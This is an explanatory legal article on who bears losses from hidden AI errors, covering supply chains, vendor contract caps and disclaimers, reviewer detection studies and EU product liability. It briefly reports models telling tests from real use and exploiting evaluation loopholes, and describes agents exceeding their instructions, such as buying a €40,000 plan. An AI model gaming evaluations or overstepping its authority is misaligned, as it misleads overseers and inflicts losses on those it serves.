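# Who Bears the Risk When Deployers Cannot Detect a Model's Failures

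## Providers, deployers and failures that testing misses

Liability for AI errors is the part of contract, tort and regulatory law that determines who pays when an AI system's output causes a loss. Most organisations that use AI buy a product that runs on a model trained by another company, then use the output in their own reports, letters, software or decisions. Somebody usually notices a mistake and fixes it within minutes. The hard cases are mistakes that look exactly like good work, such as a paragraph that reproduces someone's protected text, a citation to a source that does not exist, or a login function that lets in the wrong people. The business that passed on the output under its own name may have had no practical way to detect the mistake.

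### From the model to the person harmed

The *provider* develops a model or AI system and supplies it to others (American statutes usually say "developer"). An *integrator* builds a product on the provider's model and sells it. The *deployer*, which might be a bank, a hospital or a law firm, uses that product in its own work or offers it to its own customers. The person who suffers the loss may never have used the system or known it existed.

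Real chains are messier. Some deployers buy straight from the provider, and Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe chains in which several integrators work in sequence or side by side. (Their vocabulary is a trap for the unwary. They call the integrator the "deployer" and the deployer the "user", while the EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, keeps "deployer" for the organisation that puts the system to use.)

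Knowledge does not travel well along the chain. A provider knows many of its model's weaknesses but not what customers will do with it. Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. The deployer understands its own use best and may know nothing of the limitations that someone found further back. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why warnings fail to arrive: companies keep what they know confidential, or they do not know that they have created a risk, or the risk comes into being only when two companies' components meet. They conclude that loading every duty onto one party makes it answerable for things outside its knowledge and control. (Microsoft funded the research, though a conclusion that pulls suppliers into the scope of regulation hardly flatters a supplier.)

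That argument is about regulation and does not fully apply to compensation. A regulator can decide to blame nobody, but once a loss has happened, the injured person bears it unless a company in the chain has to pay.

### Whom to sue, and who pays in the end

Discussions of AI liability often conflate the question of whom an injured person can sue with the question of who must reimburse a company that has paid. Whom the injured person can sue depends mostly on tort and product liability law, since that person usually has no contract with the provider. Reimbursement depends largely on the contracts between the companies.

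Tarnholt is a hypothetical consultancy that writes technical reports and small programs for industrial clients. It pays an integrator €120,000 a year for a drafting and coding assistant that runs on a large provider's model. The assistant makes an error that nobody at Tarnholt could have recognised, and it costs a client €2 million. The client sues Tarnholt, because that is the company it hired, and wins.

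Tarnholt has a €2 million loss, nearly seventeen times what it pays for the product in a year. Whether it must bear that loss itself depends on *recourse*, which is the right of a party that has paid the injured person to recover some or all of the money from another responsible party. Recourse may come from the general law or from an *indemnity*, which is a promise to pay another party's legal costs and damages when a third person sues it. If the integrator had promised Tarnholt an indemnity for this kind of claim, Tarnholt could recover the loss and its legal fees from the integrator, usually without having to prove that the integrator was careless.

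The client might also have had more than one company to sue. Suppose a court finds Tarnholt responsible for 20% of the loss, the integrator for 30% and the provider for 50%. Under *joint and several liability*, the client could collect the full €2 million from any one of them. If it collected from Tarnholt, Tarnholt would have to seek €1.6 million from the other two. If the integrator were bankrupt, the remaining companies would bear its €600,000 share. If each company owed only its own share, the client would have to win against all three to establish the full claim, and would bear the bankrupt integrator's share itself.

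So a rule that is generous to the injured person can be harsh on a deployer whose contracts leave it no recourse. Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* quotes the lawyer Luke Scanlon, who says that providers of the most advanced models frequently disclaim liability for the accuracy of outputs, and warns that integrators may pass those limits on to their customers. Scanlon also warns that a failure in the underlying AI system could be systemic rather than isolated. If the same fault has hit every customer of the integrator in the same month, even a valid claim by Tarnholt against the integrator may be worth little.

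### Four grades of detectability

Both questions depend partly on whether Tarnholt should have caught the error. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a human agent's conduct or a machine's failure generally depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the responsible person took. An *undetectable failure*, then, is a wrong output that the deployer could not find with the information, tools and money reasonably available to it. How detectable a failure is varies by degree and depends on the deployer.

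Some failures are easy to detect. A lawyer can check in a legal database within a minute whether a cited case exists. A false output stated as fact, such as a case that does not exist, is a *hallucination*, and hallucinations still get through even when they are this easy to check. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), neither the lawyer nor the trial court caught the invented cases in one filing, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with made-up academic references and an invented quotation from a federal judgment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 695 documented incidents, records that an academic outside the firm found the errors after publication.

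Other errors can be found only through expensive checks. Lovable, a tool that writes whole applications from a description, produced a login function with its logic inverted, so it blocked authorised users and let others in. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A security audit would very probably have found it, but audits cost money and the customers of such tools often cannot read code. Omissions can also be expensive to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, contrasts a misquoted source, which a lawyer can compare with the original, with a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. Nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by repeating the research. A firm that buys a tool to save labour cannot repeat all of that labour. How much checking it can reasonably be expected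 to pay for depends on how likely an error is and how large the loss would be.

Deployers cannot detect some other errors because they lack the information needed to check for them. A coding assistant may give a developer code copied from an open-source project whose licence sets conditions on reuse. Wang and colleagues point out that the developer cannot tell whether the code is new, and nothing in the finished software records where it came from. Searching public code helps a little, but however much the deployer spends, it cannot rule out a match with training data it has never seen. The provider has that data and could run the comparison. If it offered customers a matching tool, they could easily check for this failure themselves.

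The last kind of fault is one that nobody could have found at release. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are the most likely source. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that their flexibility makes it impossible to list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance. Under European product law, manufacturers can plead the development-risk defence for such faults. After an accident, it will often be hard to tell whether a fault could have been found at release, because a known error looks findable in hindsight and the provider holds most of the evidence on what was knowable.

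### What an acceptance test can establish

A careful deployer tests a product on a batch of realistic tasks before relying on it, and signs the contract if it finds no failures. What can the deployer conclude from that result?

Let *p* be the chance that any single use fails, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

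$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

If we take logarithms and approximate $\ln(1-p)$ as $-p$ for small *p*, we get $np \approx 3$, or $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If Tarnholt runs 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 bad outputs over 100,000 uses. The same result would also be consistent with a failure rate of zero. To lower the upper limit to one failure in 10,000 uses, Tarnholt would need 30,000 trials without a failure, and someone competent to judge each one.

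Smaller pilots are less likely to reveal failures. *Flow-by-Flow* cites figures showing that 1.47% of medical record summaries written by language models contained a hallucination and 3.45% contained an omission. At that hallucination rate, a hospital that tested 50 summaries would have a 48% chance of seeing no hallucinations. Over 100,000 summaries, about 1,470 would contain one.

The rule also relies on optimistic assumptions. It assumes that the test tasks resemble the later work, but testers tend to write typical requests, and rare failures tend to occur on unusual ones. It assumes that the model stays the same, so the count must restart whenever the provider updates it. It also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they spot only a third of the bad outputs, a clean run of 300 is compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. For failures that no tester could identify, such as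 an unrecognised copied passage, the test puts no upper limit on the rate.

Better models fail less often, but a high score on a single try can conceal a good deal of inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks were grouped in families of four closely related prompts. The best five models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, and with several attempts they solved every family at least once. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted as solved only if the model answered every variant correctly on every repetition. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

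As in the study, a task that the product got right in March may come out wrong in April, even if the wording has changed only slightly or not at all. A test that runs each task once will not show this. The 14% figure does not estimate the share of Tarnholt's reports that will contain an error, because the researchers chose seed tasks that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception.

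Testing an agent's work over many steps costs far more than testing single answers, so much more that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* judges reliable coverage out of reach for most deployers. The providers' own tests have a different weakness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly tell a test setting from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They are concerned with dangerous capabilities rather than faulty consultancy reports, but the problem also affects a deployer that relies on the provider's test results.

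### How often people catch the errors

The usual safeguard against such failures is a human reviewer. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists: a misspelt drug name, outdated vaccination advice, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's dangerous complication of diabetes mistaken for a stomach bug. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. Afterwards 90% said that they trusted the tool. The simulation was small, limited to one hospital system and involved no real patients, so the exact fraction deserves little weight, but the physicians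 were qualified and were reading short texts in their own field.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 36 programmers. An AI agent wrote short Python functions for them, some with a defect that the automatic checks did not expose. Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases, even though the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though the extra time may not be why they caught it.

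In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. This is the most awkward result for liability, because it makes a reviewer's sincere statement that the work looked fine weak evidence that it was fine, and weak evidence that the reviewer was careless. A visible failure improved detection only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

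Experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, in *EduPanel* (2026), landed in the same region. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Incident records point the same way: Wang and colleagues classed 152 of their 695 cases as failures that went undetected until they had affected later actions or other people, and in 114 of those a person had been involved at every step. (Such databases contain only failures that somebody found eventually, so the true share is anyone's guess.)

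A second AI can catch some errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI checkers on clinical notes by giving them a flawed note and a clean version of the same note. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, eight checker designs scored the flawed note lower between 79% and 94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so between 50% and 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. In real use there is no clean version to compare with. Without one, the better of two improved methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the sound ones. A similar share of errors got past Biro's physicians, though their task was different.

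## What the contracts say: disclaimers, caps and duties to check

Standard contracts for AI services leave the customer almost entirely responsible for finding hidden errors, even though these are hard to catch. A deployer usually accepts the terms with a click. Unless it is large enough to negotiate, these terms largely determine what it can recover from its supplier.

Providers revise their terms often. The wording below from OpenAI's main business contract comes from the May 2025 version. ConductAtlas, an archive of online terms, holds a later version dated 1 January 2026, which excludes the same damages and has the same twelve-month cap. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain its rules for particular products. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025 and were still posted on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Google Cloud revised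 its Service Specific Terms sometime after 18 February 2026.

### No promise of accuracy, and a duty to check

A *warranty disclaimer* is a clause in which the seller declines to promise that the product is accurate or fit for a purpose. Anthropic supplies its services and outputs "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Google warns that its generative services may produce inaccurate output and that it does not design them to meet a customer's legal or regulatory obligations. OpenAI promises slightly more, that its services will conform in all material respects to their documentation. This helps a customer when a documented feature is missing, but probably not when a report contains an invented figure, because OpenAI expressly does not promise that content will be accurate.

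The customer is also responsible for checking outputs. OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for evaluating their accuracy. Anthropic's customers must decide whether outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them first, and must warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Some products have stricter terms. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information, and Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers of its Co-Scientist research tool to use any output that they have not reviewed, validated and meaningfully modified.

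None of these clauses distinguishes errors that a one-minute search would reveal from errors that nobody outside the provider could find. A duty to check is reasonable for an invented court case, but a customer cannot check for copied code whose origin has left no trace, so in that case the clause just makes the customer bear the loss. Anthropic also need not indemnify a customer to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own breach of the agreement, so an integrator that forgot to pass on the accuracy warning may have to dispute whether it still has the protection it expected.

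Google's terms also restrict some ways of checking a model. Customers may run benchmark tests themselves but may not let a third party run them. They may publish the results only if they include everything needed to repeat the test and let Google test the customer's own public products in return. It is debatable whether an outside auditor's accuracy review counts as a "benchmark test". Google also bans using prompts to discover a model's training data, which a deployer worried about copied text might want to do. Google has ordinary commercial reasons for both rules.

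### What Tarnholt could recover

Suppose Tarnholt's contract with its integrator copies Anthropic's wording, and Tarnholt wants to recover the €2 million it has paid its client. It must first show that the integrator broke a promise, but under the disclaimer the integrator makes few promises.

If it finds one, it then faces the exclusion of consequential loss, which is roughly loss that flows from the customer's particular circumstances and not naturally from the breach itself. The integrator will argue that Tarnholt's payment to its own client is consequential loss. If that argument succeeds, Tarnholt recovers nothing. Courts don't all treat the argument the same way, and the outcome depends on the governing law and the contract's wording.

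If Tarnholt wins, the *liability cap* applies, a ceiling on what one party can recover from the other. OpenAI and Anthropic both set theirs at twelve months' fees. Tarnholt pays €120,000 a year, so under these terms it would recover at most 6% of its loss and bear at least €1.88 million itself.

Other terms set lower caps. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set a separate cap for beta products, Google does the same for pre-release products, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use another formula. The table applies each rule to a €2 million loss, as if Tarnholt had bought directly on those terms.

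| Terms | Rule | Most that Tarnholt could recover | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic business terms, after a full year | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | €120,000 | 6% |
| The same, two monthly payments into the contract | Fees paid so far | €20,000 | 1% |
| Google Cloud, pre-release feature | The ordinary cap or $25,000, whichever is less | $25,000 | About 1% |
| Anthropic, beta service | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less | $1,000 | Under 0.1% |
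| Anthropic, consumer account at $20 a month | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | $120 | Under 0.01% |

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement accepts no liability at all for beta services.

When an error stays hidden for a long time, the liability cap can also depend on which twelve months of payments count. OpenAI counts payments made in the twelve months before the event that gave rise to liability. Anthropic refers to "the previous 12 months" without specifying the date to count back from. Under that wording, if an error surfaces two years after a customer has left, the provider could argue for counting back from the claim, which would reduce the cap to zero.

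The cap also applies to the total of a customer's claims, which matters most to integrators. Suppose Tarnholt's integrator has 100 customers of the same size and spends a quarter of its €12 million revenue on the provider's model, so its cap with the provider is €3 million. That is enough to cover one customer's €2 million loss, provided the integrator can overcome the disclaimer and the exclusion. But if a single fault in the model costs every customer €2 million, the losses come to €200 million and the cap covers 1.5% of them.

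OpenAI's exclusion and cap do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, though their limits apply only as far as the law permits.

### What the customer owes the provider

Indemnities also run from customer to provider. OpenAI's business customers agree to cover third-party claims related to their use of the services in breach of the agreement, the applications they build, or their content, which includes both inputs and outputs. If an integrator's application generates a false statement about an engineer and the engineer sues OpenAI, the clause as written requires the integrator to pay for the defence and any damages, even if the model caused the error. The cap limits the provider's liability to the integrator for a model's errors to a year's fees, but it does not apply to indemnities, so the integrator's liability to the provider for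 the same errors is unlimited.

Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the data they put in or about use that breaks Anthropic's usage rules. An ordinary wrong answer in a permitted use should not trigger it. In return, both companies indemnify customers against certain intellectual property claims, but neither offers a general indemnity for outputs that are merely wrong.

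Consumer terms, as written, are harsher on the user than business terms. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude both direct and indirect damages, and they require the user to indemnify the company for any claim arising from use of the service. They also govern Claude Pro when an organisation is the user. An employee who drafts a client's report on a personal subscription therefore replaces a liability cap of a year's business fees with one of perhaps $120. Consumer law would make many of these terms unenforceable against a private individual, but somebody using the account for work often does not count as a consumer.

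### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can spend money, send messages and delete files, so a mistake may cause a loss before anyone has an output to review. OpenAI added a section on agents to its service terms after 11 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas's change log. Customers are responsible for the actions that agents take on their behalf, and they must set limits, review what the agent does and watch their accounts. If an agent makes a mistaken payment, OpenAI directs customers to raise it with the bank or payment provider.

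Suppose Tarnholt tells an agent to renew a €500 software licence and the agent buys a €40,000 plan. When a human representative exceeds their authority, the principal can sometimes reject the deal. Tarnholt could similarly argue that the agent did not buy the plan on its behalf, and OpenAI's wording does not rule out this argument.

Other companies have closed that gap. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* collects several recent examples (PromptArmor sells alerts about such changes, so it benefits if they look alarming). Docker, which makes tools for software developers, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, whether or not anyone authorised or could have foreseen it, and requires customers to indemnify it against the resulting claims. Chase, the American bank, holds customers responsible for agents they bring to its website, even when the agent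 "exceeds the authority you gave it". By contrast, the data company Splunk makes customers responsible for approving an agent's actions but appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence.

A customer that can prove a hidden defect has a claim under Splunk's clause but could still lose under Docker's. Splunk will hold most of the evidence, though.

### When the integrator passes the terms on

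Most deployers never deal with the model provider, so their position depends on what the integrator does with the terms it has accepted. Some integrators apply the same terms to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements that binds the integrator's customer to Anthropic's commercial terms, including any future changes. Those terms are poorly suited to a customer like Tarnholt, because they cap Anthropic's liability at the fees the customer has paid for Anthropic's services, and Tarnholt has paid Anthropic nothing.

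Google's terms address part of this problem. If a customer buys through a reseller but also has a direct agreement with Google, the fees paid to the reseller are included when calculating the liability cap. However, Google is generally not liable to the extent that the customer has "claimed damages" from the reseller for the same event. Read literally, this applies even if the reseller cannot pay.

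Integrators can also pass a model provider's exclusions on to their customers without passing on its protections. IPsoft, which sells automation software, tells customers that it does not test or verify its AI outputs, binds them to its third-party providers' terms, and does not cover claims that the outputs infringe. An integrator with such terms might have a copyright indemnity from its model provider but offer its customers none.

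Now suppose that Tarnholt negotiates, and the integrator promises accurate output, with its liability capped at €1 million. Tarnholt recovers half its loss. The provider's disclaimer probably prevents the integrator from recovering any of that €1 million, so a single error costs the integrator more than eight years of Tarnholt's fees.

Fenwick's *Indemnifying for AI Output*, which advises AI start-ups, reports that large customers increasingly ask for such promises. It recommends separating infringement claims from claims about harmful content, and capping the indemnity at the fees or a multiple of them. It also warns that an uncapped indemnity can make a start-up harder to insure and can become a problem when investors examine the company. These risks matter to the deployer too, because an indemnity protects it only up to the amount the integrator can pay.

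Pinsent Masons, advising buyers, suggests that financial firms ask for the supplier's own terms with its model provider. If the supplier cannot pass on adequate protection, it may have to absorb the risk itself, or the customer must allow for the risk and add its own controls. Pinsent Masons expects suppliers to offer a separate, higher liability cap for AI-related losses as a compromise. Asking for the upstream terms takes little effort and is probably the most useful of these steps, because it shows the customer whether the supplier has any recourse against the model provider to back its own promise.

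### Sellers who promise the result

Tarnholt is also a supplier. Its client bought a technical report, not access to an AI tool, and consultants normally take responsibility for the reports they sell.

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* discusses contracts in which a vendor uses AI to produce code, analyses or reports. Customers argue that a security hole introduced by an AI coding tool is no different from one introduced by an employee, because the vendor chose the tool and is best placed to test the result. Vendors reply that results depend on what the customer supplies and how it uses the output. They add that unlimited liability is unreasonable given the fee, especially for damage that surfaces long after delivery.

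The law firm proposes assigning each risk to the party that controls it. The vendor would be responsible for delivering properly tested work that meets the specification, even if it used AI instead of staff. It would also be responsible for any vulnerability already present in the delivered code. The customer would be responsible for the data it supplied, for later changes, and for decisions made without a review it had agreed to carry out. Liability for ordinary defects can stay under the contract's general cap, with correction as the first remedy.

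This settles most disputes about visible defects sensibly. But when a failure is undetectable, it puts the loss on a vendor that had no more chance of finding the fault than its client did. Tarnholt promised its clients a result and produced it with a tool that came with no such promise, so it bears the losses it cannot pass on. It can reduce them by capping its liability in client contracts, if clients will accept a cap, or by negotiating larger promises from the integrator.

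### The survey behind the 88% figure

Articles on AI contracts often repeat that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and only 33% indemnify customers for intellectual property claims. Both numbers come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a post for a Stanford law and technology centre. The post uses data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts.

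Mack describes the evidence as "a sampling" of AI vendors' contracts. The post doesn't give the sample size, list the vendors or date the contracts, so readers cannot tell whether the numbers describe today's market. TermScout's database holds thousands of technology agreements, but that figure covers the whole collection, not just the AI sample.

Liability caps are normal in software with or without AI, which further weakens the usual reading. Among vendors of ordinary online software, 81% cap their liability, against 88% in the AI sample. If that sample held 50 contracts, the margin of error on the 88% would be about nine points either way, wider than the gap between the two figures. Warranties differ more, with 17% of the AI contracts promising that the product would match its documentation, against 42% of the others. Mack also writes that AI vendors set their caps below industry norms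 but gives no amounts.

The 33% figure is a share of vendors. The share of customers who have an indemnity could be far higher, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer some indemnity for infringing output.

### What courts will not enforce

Courts do not always enforce contract terms as written. Germany goes furthest in protecting businesses. Its Civil Code subjects standard terms to judicial review even when both sides are companies. A seller cannot use such terms to exclude liability for intent or gross negligence, or for negligent injury to life or health. Courts also reject clauses that undermine the contract's central duties. For breaches of those duties through ordinary negligence, the seller may limit its liability to the foreseeable loss typical of such a contract, but a flat cap of one year's fees can easily fall below that. Courts strike out an excessive clause entirely rather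 than reduce it to what is permitted, and the general law, which sets no cap, then applies.

German courts mostly do not review how a contract describes the service, so a seller's statement that the tool produces drafts that may be wrong can stand even where the courts would strike down an exclusion of liability.

An integrator that copies a provider's liability cap can also lose its protection if its own contract falls under a different law. Anthropic chooses Irish law and arbitration in Dublin for business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and companies in a cross-border deal are generally free to agree to that. If Tarnholt and its integrator are both German and contract under German law, the copied cap may be void. The integrator could then owe the full €2 million if it was at fault. Its own claim against the provider would fall under Irish law, which gives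 businesses that buy services much less protection against exclusions of liability.

In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars any exclusion of liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A company that excludes liability for other negligent loss, or limits its liability in its written standard terms, must prove that the clause is reasonable. For a cap, the court considers the seller's resources and whether it could have insured. In *St Albans v ICL*, decided in the 1990s, faulty software overstated a council's taxable population, so the council set its local tax too low. The council lost about £1.3 million, and the contract capped liability at £100,000. The courts found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), however, the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price paid, in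 a contract negotiated by two experienced businesses. A deployer that clicked "accept" is closer to the council's position, though it may have had more suppliers to choose from.

EU consumer law protects private individuals only. Courts can disregard standard terms that create a significant imbalance against the consumer. A supplier of digital services who wants to deliver less than a consumer could reasonably expect must point out the specific shortfall and obtain separate, express agreement to it, so a general accuracy warning deep in the terms will not do. (EU law also stops manufacturers from contracting out of product liability towards injured people.)

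American law gives commercial parties more freedom to limit their liability. New York courts, however, will not enforce a cap against gross negligence, which they define as conduct close to intentional wrongdoing. A California statute voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court confirmed that the statute covers caps as well as full exclusions. A provider that tested its model and published the error rate is unlikely to have been grossly negligent, but one that knew of a specific dangerous fault and told nobody might have been. Courts can also refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable if it is grossly one-sided and the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate it, but this argument seldom helps a business.

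Few of these arguments may reach a public courtroom, because OpenAI and Anthropic both require arbitration, which is usually private. Deployers will therefore have little case law on which clauses are enforceable.

### Whether the terms are fair

Providers have a serious case, because they usually cannot tell what depends on a model's answer. The same model, at the same price, may suggest a dinner menu or check the load on a bridge. Business customers also want providers to see little of how they use the model. Google, for example, commits not to keep prompts for longer than it needs to answer them, unless the customer agrees.

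A uniform price would fail because the cost of a failure varies so much between users. Suppose one use in 100,000 goes wrong. Covering the risk takes €20 per use if a failure costs €2 million, but only a twentieth of a cent if it costs €50. With one price for everybody, casual users would be paying for the engineers' risks and would leave, so only the engineers would remain. Morgan Lewis makes a related point about vendors in general, that liability for every consequence turns them into insurers of decisions they do not control.

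Customers can answer that a provider can know how often its model fails without seeing each use, and that only the provider can lower that rate for everyone at once. The duty to check also makes sense only if checking works, and the experiments with physicians and programmers suggest that it often does not. Contracts can also offer something between no promise and unlimited liability. Mack suggests tiers of warranty, and a provider could sell a higher cap at a price based on the customer's declared use.

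Providers already sort some customers by use. Google bars clinical use of its generative services. OpenAI sells separate products for healthcare and finance, so it knows roughly what those customers do, though not how much money depends on each answer. It could offer them a limited promise about error rates, but its published terms for those products require the customer to verify the output.

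## The EU Product Liability Directive and injured people's claims

Contract terms bind only the companies that accept them, and a person injured by a model's error has usually agreed to nothing with the provider. The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), may give that person a claim that no contract can limit. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products under *strict liability*, which means that the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The directive replaces one from 1985 and names software as a product, which ends a long dispute.

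The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. A directive binds governments, so an injured person sues under the national law that implements it.

### Who can claim, and for what

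Suppose a clinic gives its patients a health assistant that an integrator built on a large provider's model. The assistant displays an insulin dose of 40 units instead of 4. A patient injects the 40 units, suffers brain damage and loses €400,000 in earnings and care costs.

The patient can claim because he is a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. If his health insurer has already paid for his treatment, it can take over that part of the claim. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The manufacturer must compensate for all financial loss that results from any of these, including the patient's lost wages. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the €500 threshold for property claims no longer applies.

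Tarnholt, the hypothetical consultancy with the €2 million loss, cannot recover anything under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and both Tarnholt and its client are companies. Its loss is also *pure economic loss*, a financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and the directive does not cover this. As a company, Tarnholt could not claim for its servers even if the assistant had wiped them. A self-employed engineer is a natural person, but could not claim for a lathe wrecked by faulty code if the lathe was used only for work, because the directive excludes such property.

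The directive's line between private and professional use produces odd results. It covers a laptop used both at home and for work, but not the work files on it. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, a written opinion for the German parliament, Wagner (2026) gives the example of a pile-up caused by a defective product, where the owner of a private car can claim under the directive but the owner of a delivery van cannot. Wagner calls this absurd, but doubts that a country may extend its own law to cover the van, because the directive forbids national rules that are stricter or looser than its own. Martin Schmidt-Kessel, in another opinion for the parliament, sees no such obstacle.

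The van's owner can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and Tarnholt's client for breach of contract, because the directive does not affect either kind of claim.

### How unsafe the product must be

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or less safe than the law requires. Article 7 lists what a court must consider, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release, and the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Releasing a better version later does not by itself make the old one defective.

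This test works well for a brake that fails. It is harder to apply to a model that is right 99,999 times and then wrong once, because a court must decide whether to judge the single answer or the whole system. A tenfold insulin dose is plainly unsafe on its own, but the integrator can argue that its assistant makes fewer dosing errors overall than nurses do, and that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The directive does not settle the point, though its reference to what a person may expect probably favours the patient, since few people would accept a fatal dose as normal performance from a dosing tool.

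Article 15 prevents a company from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract, so the clauses that defeat Tarnholt have no effect on the patient. But a warning such as "confirm every dose with your pharmacist" is part of the product's presentation, and a court can consider it when deciding what safety people may expect. The patient can reply that the integrator should have foreseen people skipping the check, since even physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts in the simulation by Biro and colleagues.

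The manufacturers' liability to the patient stays the same even if a nurse at the clinic saw the figure and did not challenge it, because Article 13 rules out a reduction for a third party's mistake. A court may still reduce the award for the patient's own fault.

### Whether a wrong answer is only information

The patient's claim could fail before a court considers any of this. In 2016 an Austrian newspaper printed a column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction. In *Krone* (C-65/20), decided in 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper and the 1985 directive did not cover services.

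The new directive covers some digital services, which weakens that reasoning. But recital 13, part of the explanatory preamble, says that information is not a product. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), gives as examples bare source code and the content of e-books and media files. Wagner concludes that grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot creates no product liability, even if somebody is injured. Wagner thinks this is the right result because a product safety test is a poor tool for balancing freedom of information against the protection of reputation and privacy.

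The opposing argument starts from the same recital, which names AI systems as an example of software. An e-book reader that displays an author's mistake has worked properly, but in the insulin case the software itself produced the figure of "40 units", and it was supposed to produce the right one. If an automatic pump running the same program injected 40 units, everyone would agree that the pump was defective. It would be strange if the manufacturer could escape liability by showing the number on a screen and leaving the patient to press the plunger. Concerns about free expression also have little to do with a dose calculation.

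That argument is strongest for a tool built to calculate doses, and weaker for a general chatbot that someone asks about horseradish, a situation close to the one in *Krone*. The patient's lawyers would therefore present the assistant as a faulty calculator and avoid the word "advice". No court has ruled on either kind of tool under the new rules.

Similarly, source code that an assistant writes may count as information on its own, but a finished program that runs on that code is software and therefore a product.

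### When a deployer counts as a manufacturer

The integrator is liable to the patient as the manufacturer of the assistant. The provider is liable as the manufacturer of a component. A component can be any tangible or intangible item that the integrator has built into its product or connected to it, including a model that the assistant reaches over the internet. If the provider is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable alongside it.

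The clinic is normally not a manufacturer. If it only passes on the integrator's product, it is at most a distributor. A distributor is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. But the clinic becomes a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the assistant and so presents itself as the maker. Many businesses rebrand AI products this way, probably without realising that they take on a manufacturer's liability.

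Tarnholt places no software on the market when it uses an assistant to draft a report. Januschewsky reaches the same view about a tax adviser who prepares letters with ChatGPT. But Tarnholt also sells small programs. If one of them controls a press and an error in it crushes a worker's hand, the worker can sue Tarnholt as the manufacturer, even if an AI tool wrote the faulty line and nobody at Tarnholt could have spotted it.

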